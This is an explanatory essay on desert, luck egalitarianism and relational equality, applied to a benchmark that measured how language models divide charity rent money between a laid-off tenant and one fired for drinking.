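# Language models' judgments of who deserves what, and the risks of training them in

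## What it means to judge that someone deserves help

In moral philosophy, desert is what a person ought to get because of what they have done or what they are like, such as a good grade for good work or a penalty for a crime. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in many decisions where desert could matter. People ask them for advice, websites use them to moderate posts, and employers use them to screen applicants. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) points out that institutions are also considering them for decisions about lending, housing and welfare eligibility. In any of these tasks, a model may treat someone worse because their trouble looks like their own fault.

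To test 14 models, Lukk wrote a pair of requests to a charity for help with this month's rent. Both tenants face eviction, and their requests differ only in why they lost their jobs. One lost a job when the employer laid off staff after months of weak sales, and the other was fired for missing too many shifts because of drinking. The test also included variants, such as a tenant who quit in the hope of finding better work, and a fired tenant who has since started treatment and stayed sober for over 30 days.

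The difference is plainest when the charity has $1,000 and its model gives $700 to the laid-off tenant and $300 to the fired one. If each tenant talks to a chatbot instead, the replies can still differ. The laid-off tenant might get sympathy, a list of rent-relief programmes and a draft letter to the landlord, while the fired tenant gets a remark about choices and a suggestion to deal with the drinking first. A model could also decline to write a fundraising appeal for the fired tenant. No model refused a request in Lukk's test, but Lukk asked only for numbers, so the test provides no evidence about tone or advice.

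### Desert and the things people confuse it with

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the usual formula as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a subject, M is a way of treating them, and B is the desert base, the fact about them that makes the treatment fitting. One such claim is that the fired tenant (S) deserves less help (M) in virtue of having lost a job through drinking (B). Another is that the laid-off tenant deserves more in virtue of having worked steadily. Either claim would yield the $700 and $300 split, the first as a penalty and the second as a bonus. Most theorists hold that only past and present facts about a person can be a desert base, though a few defend desert based on what someone will do in the future.

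Philosophers disagree about whether people must be responsible for the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* lists cases that challenge this requirement. Diners poisoned by a careless restaurant seem to deserve compensation, and a sick child seems to deserve care, though they did nothing to cause their suffering. If suffering alone can be a base, almost everyone who needs help also deserves it, and the fired tenant deserves help for facing eviction just as the laid-off tenant does. The argument about models uses a narrower sense of desert judgment, which is treating someone better or worse because their situation seems earned or seems their own fault, whether or not anyone states that reason.

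*Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adopts David Wiggins's account, on which a person needs what they must have to avoid harm. Rent money is a stock example. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, counts it among the needs that carry moral weight, unlike the need for a match to light a cigarette. One natural measure of need is the gap between what someone has and what they require. A model might give the laid-off tenant $700 because it has inferred, rightly or wrongly, that the tenant has more dependants or older debts, and so a bigger gap.

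In the United States, the gap may well go the other way. Workers who claim unemployment benefits must generally have lost their jobs through no fault of their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Compensation, Strikes and Lockouts in 2025* (2026). A worker fired for misconduct can lose a year of payments, as happened to the claimant in the Oregon Employment Appeals Board's *Employment Appeals Board Decision 2026-EAB-0576* (2026). Whether shifts missed through drinking count as misconduct depends on the state and the facts. Where they do, the laid-off tenant can collect weekly benefits and the fired tenant cannot, so a model that considered only need would have some reason to reverse the award.

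Those benefit rules are an example of entitlement, which is what an institution's rules give a person. What people are entitled to often differs from what they deserve. The Stanford entry on desert gives the example of a rich grandfather who leaves everything to a vicious grandchild. That grandchild is entitled to the money but doesn't deserve it, while a kind, poor grandchild deserves some of it but is entitled to nothing. Similarly, an official who rejects the fired worker's claim is applying a rule and doesn't need an opinion about what drinkers deserve.

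Rules can also make fault matter in unexpected ways. Michigan's emergency relief programme must check whether applicants for relocation help caused their own emergency, according to the Michigan Department of Health & Human Services' *SER Quick Reference Charts* (2023). For rent, the check is based on the payment record. Under the manual, as quoted in a ruling by Michigan LARA (2014), the state's licensing and regulatory department, the test is whether the household had good cause for missing payments in the last six months, "regardless of the reason they are in need". A tenant fired for drinking could pass that test if they had always paid on time, while a laid-off tenant who had skipped rent when still earning could fail it. If the charity's own rules reserved most of the fund for people who had lost work in layoffs, the $700 and $300 would be a matter of entitlement.

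Responsibility can be causal or moral. People are causally responsible for what they bring about, but morally responsible only if they also had the right sort of control and understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. From the words "fired for drinking", we know why the tenant lost the job but not how much control the tenant had, which is a hard question when someone is severely dependent on alcohol. A model could split the money by cause alone, without making a moral judgment, much as an insurer pays for storm damage but not for wear.

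A person can also be morally responsible for an outcome without deserving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He is responsible for his death, which is why we praise him, but he did not deserve to die. Similarly, the fired tenant may be fully responsible for losing the job and still not deserve to lose a home over it. The same entry distinguishes judging a person from deciding what people owe one another. Someone can disapprove of the tenant's drinking and still believe that it doesn't change the tenant's claim on the fund.

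Blame is a response to a person for something wrong or bad about their conduct, attitudes or character. (When we say that a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour, we mean only that it was the cause.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes a long disagreement over whether the response is a judgment, an emotion, a change in how one relates to the person, or a form of protest. If blame requires resentment, it is doubtful that current models blame anyone, but that hardly matters to the tenant who reads a reproachful sentence. Reproach also doesn't always come with a smaller award. A model could award each tenant $500 and still lecture the one who was fired, or it could award that tenant $300 in entirely kind words, although the smaller award might itself be a reprimand.

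Forward-looking reasons are the hardest to tell from desert in practice. They concern future effects, such as risk, incentives and the chance that help will work. The fired tenant may be more likely to be short on rent again next month, so that the money only postpones the eviction. Help with no conditions might weaken the motive to stop drinking. These reasons can favour giving someone what they plainly do not deserve, as when officials grant a hostage-taker television time to save the hostages. They can also justify practices that look like blame. The philosopher Derk Pereboom rejects blame based on desert but would keep some of our blaming habits because they protect potential victims and help people improve.

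Past conduct is evidence about the future, so one detail can serve both kinds of reason, as with Lukk's sober tenant. Across medical, rent and education requests, models gave an average of $795 more to people who described steps toward recovery than to people with the same history who did not, although one model, Grok 4.20, raised that average considerably. The extra money is equally consistent with a better forecast for these people and with credit for making amends.

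### Judgments that appear only in the pattern

A model judges desert explicitly if it writes, for example, that a fired tenant brought the trouble on themselves. It can also judge implicitly, without saying so. Lukk's test could show only implicit judgments, because its prompts asked for whole numbers "with no explanation or reasoning". A single award of $300 would prove little, since the order of the requests or a name might explain it. The evidence comes from many pairs of prompts that differ in only one detail. That detail can be a responsibility cue, such as "laid off" or "fired for drinking", which bears on whose fault the trouble was. If awards keep changing when only the cue changes, the model is responsibility-sensitive.

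When the models that Lukk tested divided $10,000 among five requests, they gave those with an outside cause $469 more on average than those with a mildly self-inflicted one. Requests with a mildly self-inflicted cause in turn got $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. The gap between people in the position of the two tenants is therefore about $1,160. The typical model split the money equally every time when requests differed only in a name that suggested race or gender, but did so about 3% of the time when they differed in the cause of the need.

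"Implicit judgment" here describes the model's answers and doesn't imply that it holds a secret opinion. The pattern shows that the cue makes a difference, but not which of the reasons above explains it. Lukk's standard prompt asked for awards by "funding priority", which could mean almost any of them. On a subset of requests, Lukk also tried prompts that named a criterion. The typical gap in awards between needs with outside causes and mildly self-inflicted ones was $165 under the standard wording, $381 when the prompt asked who was most deserving, and $280 when it asked who would benefit most. If the gap were purely about desert, asking about benefit should have shrunk it. The models may take the cause of a need as a clue to how much good the money will do, or naming any criterion may make them less inclined to split the money evenly, and these results can't distinguish between the two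 explanations.

### Where a model's answers come from

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably act as an assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They show it example answers and train it to produce similar ones. Raters, either people or other AI models, then compare answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict those choices, and adjust the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Many companies also write rules of conduct and use them to guide the raters or to grade answers directly. Judgments about who deserves help could enter at any of these points. The text used to train the base model contains centuries of opinion about the idle and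 the unlucky poor. Raters may like or dislike a reply that chides the drinker. A rule against moralising might soften the reply's tone without changing the award. Lukk suggests that equal splits across race and gender, but not across causes of need, are consistent with training aimed at some biases and not others. Checking this would require a model whose whole training process is public.

### Three views of what models should do

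Some people think models should take responsibility into account because, when there is too little for everyone, those who did not cause their own trouble have a stronger claim. Luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, is one philosophical basis for this. Defenders of neutrality about desert think past fault should not change how a model treats a person, although need, entitlement and, in some versions, future effects still can. Others think the model should follow the judgments of the public, or of the institution in charge, without applying a standard of its own.

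Part of the disagreement is about values. Miller (1998), in *Desert and merit*, asks why people's past deeds should determine how we treat them in the future, a question that is more pressing when a home is at stake. Another question is whose answer counts. Miller observes in later work that popular ideas of justice give desert a central place alongside need, but few philosophers are willing to do so. Lukk compares models' judgments with the pattern in the public's, warns against treating that pattern as a theory of justice, and leaves open whether models should copy it or overcome it.

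The remaining questions are factual. Miller also asks how we can know what people deserve when we cannot see inside their heads, and a model that has three sentences about a stranger's drinking is in a worse position than most to know. It also matters whether the gaps in awards reflect fault or something correlated with it, whether they carry over into advice, moderation and hiring, whether post-training creates them or only fails to remove them, and what else changes in a model when its developers train a standard of desert into it. Someone who thinks the fired tenant should get less could still want models kept out of the decision if the answers are bad enough.

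## The case for models that take responsibility into account

The main philosophical argument for letting help depend on responsibility came from egalitarians who wanted to repair a theory they mostly accepted. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that economic inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off group as well off as it can be, a rule he called the difference principle. *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025) describes a common complaint that this principle requires transfers to people who are poor because of laziness they could have avoided. If the two tenants facing eviction are equally poor, the difference principle gives no reason to favour the one who was laid off over the one who lost a job through drinking.

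Rawls had a reply. How hard people try depends partly on their abilities and circumstances, nobody can work out how much of the effort is to their own credit, and so rewarding desert is impracticable. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, answers that this difficulty hardly justifies rewarding effort at a rate of 0 percent, when a rate somewhere between 0 and 100 is also available. Cohen's answer applies equally to models. A model can't tell how far the drinking was up to the tenant, but if it ignores responsibility altogether it in effect guesses that the right weight is zero. (Zero could still be the safest guess, if wrongly refusing someone rent does more harm than wrongly granting it.)

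Cohen also finds Rawls inconsistent. Rawls expects people with expensive tastes to bear the whole cost of them, because they helped form those tastes. If partial responsibility for a taste brings a full penalty, it is hard to see why partial responsibility for effort should bring no reward.

### Brute luck and option luck

In two articles published in 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck. Option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles" turn out, where people accept a risk that they should have anticipated and might have declined. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, while someone struck by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Luck egalitarians commonly hold that governments should compensate people for the effects of brute luck but not for those of option luck. Dworkin rejected the label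 "luck egalitarian", though philosophers often credit him with founding the view.

Leaving option luck alone is a matter of fairness to those who did not gamble. Dworkin, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice and luck, held that "people should pay the price of the life they have decided to lead". Cautious people give up the chance of large gains in exchange for safety. Gamblers who could pass their losses on to the cautious would keep that chance while other people carried the risk.

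The laid-off tenant looks like a victim of brute luck. Lukk's variant, in which the tenant quit in the hope of finding better work, is close to a textbook gamble. The tenant who drank is harder to classify. Hardly anyone deliberately weighs an evening's drinking against the chance of losing a job, but a worker who keeps missing shifts should probably expect to lose it.

Someone who suddenly goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck, but if they had turned down suitable and affordable insurance, Dworkin would count their resulting poverty as option luck. By the same reasoning, the laid-off tenant's trouble is partly option luck if that tenant could easily have saved a month's rent and chose not to. Many outcomes mix the two kinds of luck. The Stanford entry describes a farmer who must choose between a 75% chance of losing the crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding.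 The farmer's choice could change the risk by only five percentage points, so most of any loss is brute luck. A cue such as "laid off" or "fired for drinking" therefore isn't enough for a model to tell which kind of luck is involved.

### Choice and control

Cohen thinks the purpose of equality is to eliminate involuntary disadvantage, meaning disadvantage the sufferer can't be held responsible for. He compares two people who each need far more money than others to reach the same level of welfare. One needs dialysis, and the other buys food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. Cohen argues that the shopper is exploiting everyone else if they have to pay for his avoidable waste, and that egalitarians should object to this for the same reason they object to any other exploitation. Because he sees responsibility as part of equality,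 Cohen praised Dworkin for taking over "the most powerful idea in the arsenal of the anti-egalitarian right".

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, starts with two people with identical tastes, abilities and resources who gamble for high stakes, leaving one rich and the other poor. Arneson thinks it would be inappropriate to insist on equal welfare afterwards. He thinks people should have equal opportunity for welfare. By welfare he means the satisfaction of a person's considered, self-interested preferences. He pictures each life as a tree of choices, with a probability attached to each outcome. Opportunities are equal when the best route through each person's tree has the same expected welfare, the second-best routes also match, and so on.

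Arneson adds a condition that matters a great deal for the tenant who drank. People with the same options may differ in how well they know them, how well they choose among them, and whether they have the strength of character to carry out their choice. Their opportunities are effectively equal only if they are equal in these abilities, if better options exactly make up for weaker abilities, or if they are responsible for the weakness. Two workers with the same job and wage do not have equal opportunities if one of them, through no fault of their own, finds it far harder to stay away from drink.

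The economist John Roemer also makes equal opportunity a condition. In a Boston Review essay, he argues that people who are free to choose how to live must answer for their choices, since otherwise the freedom is empty. But this holds only if their opportunities were equal before they chose and society insures them against bad brute luck. Few applicants to a rent fund have lived under those conditions. Some luck egalitarians conclude that differences in choice justify little of the inequality we see, because people choose from such different positions. Someone could accept the whole theory, with its conditions, and still object when a model gives the fired tenant less.

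Luck egalitarians also disagree about what makes something option luck. On choice-based accounts, it is option luck if the person substantially and voluntarily chose it, and on control-based accounts, if the person controls or controlled it. Brouwer and Mulligan (2018), in *Why not be a desertist?*, describe an easy case in which Alice bets a large sum on black at roulette and loses. The two accounts agree about her because she both chose and controlled her participation in the gamble. They disagree about Bert, who chooses to ride his motorcycle recklessly and has an accident that would have happened even if he had ridden carefully. On a choice-based account, Bert can justly bear the cost of his injuries because he chose to be reckless. On a control-based account, he has a claim to compensation because he had no control over whether the accident occurred.

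Something similar could easily happen to the fired tenant. Suppose the employer closed the whole site a week after the dismissal. On a control-based account, the tenant would be in much the same position as the colleagues who lost their jobs in the closure, but on a choice-based account the drinking would still count. Conversely, a tenant who dithers over asking for sick leave until it is too late had control over the outcome but may never have made a choice. Which account a model uses matters in practice, because a control-based model would have to find out what the employer would have done anyway, and a tenant asking for help with rent is unlikely to mention it.

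Cohen concedes that all of this may depend on whether anyone has free will, and calls that "just tough luck". But he adds that genuine choice is a matter of degree. For example, the more relevant information a person had, the less they can complain about the result. The case for compensation gets stronger as the choice becomes less genuine. A model that followed Cohen would place tenants on a scale by how genuine their choices were, instead of sorting them into the responsible and the blameless.

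### Which consequences the chooser should bear

Knowing that someone made a choice doesn't tell us how much of what followed they should have to bear. Brouwer and Kloeg give the example of Agnes, who is hurt rescuing a neighbour from a burning house. She chose to go in, so on many luck egalitarian accounts her injuries are bad option luck. That leaves open whether she should pay her whole medical bill, and whether she should also compensate her employer for the weeks she can't work. To answer these questions, luck egalitarians need a principle of stakes, a rule that determines which consequences of a choice the chooser should bear.

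The simplest rule is contextualism, under which people bear all the actual consequences of their choices. If Agnes decided against health insurance, she pays her medical bill, however large. One weakness of this rule is that how bad the consequences are depends on circumstances nobody chose. If two workers miss the same number of shifts through drinking, one may have a patient manager and get a warning, while the other has a strict manager and a high rent, and ends up facing eviction. Contextualism makes each of them bear the result, so it keeps much of the luck that the theory was supposed to remove.

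A desert-based rule makes people bear only the consequences they deserve. Agnes probably deserves to have her costs covered, since she did something praiseworthy. The fired tenant would bear the loss of their job, if they deserve it, but not the loss of their home. This rule gives the most humane answers in both cases, but whoever applies it must already have a view of what people deserve for drinking or for rescuing someone.

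Under a consequentialist rule, people bear whatever losses it is best for society that they bear, and receive rewards on the same basis. Agnes again gets her money, because rescues benefit society. The charity should pay the tenant's rent if an eviction would cost the city more in emergency shelter, but perhaps not if paying would lead many other people to neglect their jobs. Past choices still determine who is exposed to a loss, but the expected effects on society determine whether they bear it. In *Intuition about Justice*, a review of experiments on what people find fair, Brouwer and Mulligan (2024) judge that this rule fits ordinary intuitions even less well than contextualism does. They mention two other possible rules. A democratic process could set the stakes, or people could bear the consequences of their choices only up to the point where others would come to dominate them.

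### Desert as a rival theory

Brouwer and Mulligan think people should replace luck egalitarianism with desertism, rather than just revise it to account for desert. Desertism is the view that it is unjust when people do not get what they deserve. In the version they defend, people deserve income and other goods according to what they contribute to society.

They argue from three cases. In the first, which resembles Agnes's, Tracy is injured while pulling a neighbour from a burning house. Luck egalitarianism gives her no claim to compensation unless its defenders add to it. In the second, Bill Gates becomes rich through intelligence, a work ethic and wealthy parents, none of which he chose. Luck egalitarians would redistribute his wealth, whereas desertists would let him keep at least some of it because he made a real contribution. In the third, the government of an imaginary state called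 Ludville corrects every inequality due to brute luck but also burns most of what its citizens produce, leaving them close to starvation. Luck egalitarians would not call this unjust, because they care about how people fare compared with each other, but desertists would, because people receive far less than they contributed.

The philosopher Nir Eyal has tried to defend luck egalitarianism against cases like Tracy's. On his version, people lose their claim only if their choice was culpable, meaning free and at least somewhat morally wrong. The models in Lukk's test ranked stigmatised causes, such as drinking, below mildly self-inflicted ones. Dworkin's distinction gives no obvious support to that ranking, since the tenant who quit to look for better work took, if anything, the more deliberate gamble. Eyal's version could support it, if it is somewhat wrong to drink until one misses work but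 not wrong to quit a job.

Brouwer and Mulligan object that Eyal has to give up neutrality, the principle that the state should not justify its actions by appeal to a particular conception of the good life. They admit that desertism is not neutral either. A company whose model serves people of every religion and outlook would face the same objection if it trained the model to mark some choices as culpable.

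Desertism of this kind would not punish the tenant for drinking as a vice. Brouwer and Mulligan insist that economic desert is based on contribution, not virtue, just as the fastest runner deserves the medal however badly he behaves off the track. A model that followed them would ask what each tenant had contributed. A fired tenant with 20 years of steady work might deserve more help than a laid-off tenant who had started a month before. Someone who had never been able to work or contribute in any other way would deserve nothing on this basis, and could get help only on another ground, such as need. Brouwer and Mulligan accept that other values are probably necessary at some level, but they count it in desertism's favour that it gets so many cases right without them. That advantage is small for a fund whose whole purpose is to meet urgent need.

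The evidence about public opinion also doesn't help much with the fired tenant. In their 2024 review, Brouwer and Mulligan found that desert fits people's intuitions better than luck egalitarianism does in cases of good option luck, good brute luck and bad brute luck. They left out bad option luck, the category the fired tenant would fall into, because they saw too little research on how people think society should treat praiseworthy choices that leave the person who makes them worse off.

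### Roemer's way of measuring effort

To apply any of this to real people, someone has to separate effort from circumstance. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, offers a procedure in which society first lists the circumstances for which it will not hold people responsible, such as their parents' income. People with the same circumstances form a type. Effort covers the actions for which society does hold people responsible.

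Raw amounts of effort are not comparable across types. Children in well-funded schools stay in education longer on average than children in poorly funded ones, and no child chose which group to be in. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their own type. In his example, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. A disadvantaged person whose effort is 1.25 ranks at the top of their type, while an advantaged person with the same effort ranks only a quarter of the way up theirs. Roemer concludes that the first person tried very hard and the second did not.

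In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben apply for a job. Ana comes from a disadvantaged group and scored 70 on a test, which puts her at the 90th percentile of that group. Ben comes from an advantaged group and scored 80, which puts him at the 60th percentile of his. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example spreads scores evenly from 25 to 75 in Ana's group and from 50 to 100 in Ben's.

| Rank within own group | Score in the disadvantaged group | Score in the advantaged group |
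|---|---|---|
| 60th percentile | 55 | 80 (Ben) |
| 90th percentile | 70 (Ana) | 95 |

At every rank, the advantaged group scores 25 points more. That gap comes from circumstances, so Ben gets no credit for it. Ana is at the 90th percentile of her group, and Ben is at the 60th percentile of his. Within either group, moving from the 60th to the 90th percentile adds 15 points, which Roemer attributes to effort. Ben's 10-point lead is therefore 25 points of circumstance minus 15 points of effort. With Ben's circumstances and her own rank, Ana would have scored 95.

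It doesn't follow that the employer should hire Ana. If the score of 80 means that Ben can already do the job better, there is a forward-looking reason to prefer him, and Roemer's measure of effort doesn't remove it. The procedure's main use is in choosing policies. Write v(t, p, φ) for the outcome that a person of type t at rank p gets under policy φ. At each rank, Roemer takes the outcome of whichever type does worst, and he then chooses the policy that makes the average of these minimums as high as possible:

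maximise over φ: ∫₀¹ minₜ v(t, p, φ) dp

In the example, the disadvantaged group does worse at every rank, and its average score is 50. Suppose that moving money between schools would raise all of its scores by 10 and lower all of the advantaged group's by 12. If the groups are the same size, the overall average falls from 62.5 to 61.5, so a planner who cared only about the total would refuse. Roemer would accept because his figure, which here is the disadvantaged group's average, rises from 50 to 60. He would leave inequalities within each group alone, except where changing them raised that average.

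The weak point of Roemer's procedure is that it counts everything missing from the list of circumstances as effort. If Ana had a gifted teacher and her equally hard-working neighbour had a sick parent to look after, the procedure would record the difference between them as a difference in effort. Roemer acknowledges this, and also that the procedure doesn't distinguish effort from luck. He calls the assumption politically conservative because it attributes too much to effort and so leaves disadvantaged types with less compensation than they should get.

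Roemer's *Boston Review* essay applies the procedure to health and shows how much the list of circumstances can change a judgment of responsibility. He supposes that the median 60-year-old white female professor has smoked for 8 years, and the median 60-year-old black male steelworker for 30. Since each is at the median for their type, Roemer treats them as equally responsible, and if society pays all of the professor's costs for lung cancer, it should pay all of the steelworker's. He adds that a biological predisposition to nicotine addiction belongs on the list as soon as doctors can measure it, so smoking that had seemed a matter of personal responsibility would then be attributed partly to circumstance.

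If the list also includes a predisposition to alcohol dependence, the fired tenant should be compared with people who have a similar predisposition and background. If half of them missed as many shifts or more, the tenant has shown an ordinary degree of responsibility, regardless of what the employer thought. A laid-off tenant with every advantage might rank lower in responsibility among people with the same advantages. But Roemer's procedure needs data on whole populations and a list of circumstances that he expects society to agree on. A model that judges one letter at a time has neither unless someone supplies them.

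### The uninsured driver

The best-known objection to luck egalitarianism is that it is too harsh on people with bad option luck. Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the term in a 1999 critique, thinks equality concerns how people relate to one another. She describes an uninsured driver who negligently makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. When the emergency technicians learn that he was at fault and has no insurance, they leave him by the road to die. Anderson argued that leaving him to die would be just according to Eric Rakowski, who defended a contextualist principle of stakes.

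Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* replies that none of the philosophers Anderson criticised held such a position. Dworkin supported social insurance, and Philippe Van Parijs a basic income for everyone. Even Rakowski thought there might be sound paternalistic reasons to ensure that people have health and accident insurance. Roemer had asked only how the patient and the state should share a bill, not whether to treat someone who can't pay. Knight's reply shows that the philosophers didn't hold the view Anderson attacked, but not that their central principle would require saving the driver, since the safety nets might rest on other principles. Brouwer and Kloeg list three ways to answer the objection itself.

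A luck egalitarian can accept the result and say that the driver has no claim of justice to treatment, although the technicians may still have a duty of charity to treat him. Cohen draws a similar line about someone who deliberately developed an expensive interest, knowing the cost. He would find it much easier to say that charity requires us to help this person than that justice does. This answer is consistent, but it implies that technicians who drive away are heartless without wronging the driver, which many people will find hard to believe. It also gives little guidance to a rent fund, which is a charity and still has to decide what charity requires.

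Others add a second value. Knight would let urgent need override responsibility at first, so the technicians treat the driver. Responsibility would count again afterwards, when the government could bill him if he can afford it. Marc Fleurbaey reaches a similar result for a motorcyclist who knowingly rides without a helmet and is badly hurt, because Fleurbaey thinks justice forbids leaving anyone very badly off. I find no fault with the verdict, but the answer is incomplete until its defenders say how urgent a need must be to override responsibility. Brouwer and Mulligan press luck egalitarians on this sort of question about which value takes priority. Knight also allows the prudent to come before the negligent when both are in need, so if two drivers are injured and there is one ambulance, the careless driver might still be left behind. That is less harsh than Anderson's case, because somebody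 has to wait, but a rent fund faces the same kind of shortage.

The remaining option is to revise luck egalitarianism so that it requires public insurance. Knight sets out an argument for this, which starts from the premise that some people will predictably fail to insure themselves and a humane society will feel obliged to treat them when they are hurt. Prudent people would then have to pay for the negligent, which is unfair, so the state should tax everyone in advance and treat everyone. The driver would be treated under this scheme, but because of the premise that society must treat the negligent, which rests on humanity. The concern with responsibility only settles who pays. The argument also depends on the power to tax, and a charity can't collect premiums from tenants before they get into trouble.

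A charity could, however, borrow an idea from Peter Vallentyne, who thinks justice permits a society to share out the results of good and bad gambles as long as it announces the scheme beforehand. A rent fund could likewise publish a rule that it will help applicants whatever the cause of their trouble. Its donors would know what they were paying for, and a luck egalitarian of Vallentyne's kind would have no reason to want the fund's model to override that rule.

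### What the model would have to know about the two tenants

With $1,000 to divide and no such rule, the fair split depends largely on what it would take to keep each tenant housed. If $500 each would stop both evictions, a luck egalitarian who puts urgent need first would split the money equally. Giving $700 to the laid-off tenant and $300 to the fired tenant would give the first $200 more than needed and leave the second to be evicted. If each landlord insisted on $700, the fund could save only one tenancy, and responsibility could reasonably decide which. The laid-off tenant would then get at least $700. The unequal split makes the most sense when every extra dollar helps, for instance because both landlords accept part payment. Even then, Cohen's point about degrees applies, so if a fully genuine choice would justify cutting the fired tenant's share from $500 to $300, a half-genuine choice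 would justify cutting it only to $400.

Setting that figure would require knowing how dependent on alcohol the tenant was, whether treatment was available, and whether the tenant understood that the job was at risk. On a control-based account, it would also require knowing whether the tenant would have lost the job anyway. The same kinds of facts would be needed about the laid-off tenant, who may have turned down a safer job or spent savings that would have covered the rent. The two requests include almost none of this information. Asking for it would be intrusive, and Jonathan Wolff has objected that people lose respect when they must prove that their failure was not their fault.

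The theory is much less useful for a chatbot that advises each tenant separately. Luck egalitarians care about how people fare compared with each other, and they want the fired tenant to get less so that other people don't bear the consequences of that tenant's choice. But a list of rent-relief programmes isn't scarce, so leaving half of it out of the reply to the fired tenant doesn't make the laid-off tenant any better off.

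## The case for models that stay neutral about desert

Defenders of neutrality about desert think a model should ignore past fault when it makes decisions, even when money is short. They have to say what the model should do instead, and people use "neutral" for at least four different policies.

### Four policies for the rent fund

A model that gives no verdict does not decide how to split the $1,000. It checks that both requests are complete, lists what each tenant owes and by when, and passes the requests to the charity's staff. If a tenant talks to it directly, it drafts the letter to the landlord without mentioning the drinking. Staff still have to divide the money, and a tired staff member may be harder on the fired tenant than the model would have been. The model can also influence the result without ranking anyone, for instance if its summary of the fired tenant's request opens with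 the drinking.

Under equal shares, each tenant gets $500. If both landlords accept that, both tenants stay housed and no other split does better. If each landlord insists on $700, the fund spends all its money and both tenants still lose their homes. Equal shares also don't depend on need, so a tenant who owes $200 gets as much as one who owes $900.

A lottery gives applicants equal chances instead of equal shares. The charity tosses a coin, pays $700 to the winner's landlord and keeps $300 for the next applicant. If each landlord wants $700, the lottery saves one home and equal shares save none, but if each would accept $500, the lottery still saves one and equal shares save two. The charity would be unwise to commit to either policy before it knew what the landlords would accept.

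A charity could also publish a rule and have the model apply only that. If the rule is that the earliest court date comes first, the model can compare two dates without judging anyone's drinking. But a published rule can also refer to fault, as when a fund helps only people who lost work in layoffs. A model that applies such a rule makes no desert judgment of its own, yet the fired tenant still does worse because of past fault. People who think fault should never count will want the rule to leave it out. Those who object only to the model's judging can accept any rule the charity has a right to make, so their position is close to the view that models should follow the institution in charge.

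### Equality between people

One argument for keeping models neutral about fault comes from relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is about people standing as equals, not about correcting for luck. In the lecture *Social Equality*, the political philosopher Jonathan Wolff finds an early version in the historian R. H. Tawney, who in 1931 named the enemies of equality as snobbery (looking down on people) and servility (looking up to them). Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) turned the idea into a theory of what citizens owe one another, which she calls democratic equality.

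On this theory, citizens owe one another lifelong access to whatever they need to avoid oppression and function as equals. That includes food, shelter, medical care, education, the chance to work and political rights. The guarantee doesn't depend on how prudently anyone has lived. Anderson calls homelessness "a condition of profound unfreedom", and she thinks even convicted criminals keep their claim to shelter, so a tenant who drank and lost a job would certainly keep theirs.

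Anderson also objects to the judgments about people's choices that a responsibility-sensitive system requires. She describes a man who began smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. To decide whether he should get free treatment, other people must judge whether he ought to have resisted smoking more firmly, given the pressure from his comrades, the calming effect of cigarettes in combat and his later chances to quit. A model would have to make similar judgments about the tenant's drinking. Anderson thinks it disrespectful for the state to pass such judgments. She adds, following the economist F. A. Hayek, that if help depends on these judgments, people have to live by others' views of how they should have used their opportunities.

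If Anderson is right, a model can't avoid the insult by judging silently. She imagines a State Equality Board that compensates people for their lack of talent, with a letter explaining that they have little to offer. She argues that self-respecting citizens would reject the principle behind the letters even if the board kept it secret. By her argument, an award of $300 with no explanation is no more respectful than one with a reproach attached. Her objection therefore applies to the implicit judgments that Lukk measured as well as to any lecture about drinking.

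Democratic equality doesn't support equal shares, however. Anderson wants everyone to have enough to function as an equal, and someone who can't walk may need much more money than someone who can. The tenant with the larger debt could likewise have a claim to more of the fund. She also doesn't explain how to divide a sum too small for everyone, since she is describing what a whole society should guarantee. A lottery would be a natural extension of her theory when two people have equal claims and the charity can meet only one.

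### What the claimant has to reveal

Wolff came to a related objection in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was making unemployment benefit more conditional. In the lecture, he recalls noticing that luck egalitarians seemed to recommend much the same policy as the most right-wing government Britain had had. *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (Wolff, 1998) describes someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for help, this person must "make out a convincing case that one is a failure", which Wolff calls a shameful revelation. According to Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, Wolff accepts that it isn't unfair for people to have less if they are responsible for having less, but he objects to what the state must put people through to find out whether they are responsible.

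Suppose the rent fund's chatbot has to establish whose fault each tenant's trouble is. The laid-off tenant explains that the warehouse let twelve people go in March. The model asks why the tenant hasn't found another job, since other warehouses nearby are hiring. "I've applied to nine," the tenant replies. The model asks what went wrong. Admitting to half-hearted applications would weaken the claim, so the tenant has to write something like, "I'm slow with the scanners, and they can all find somebody quicker." The model asks whether any of the employers put that in writing. The tenant eventually gets the rent money by proving that nobody wants to hire them.

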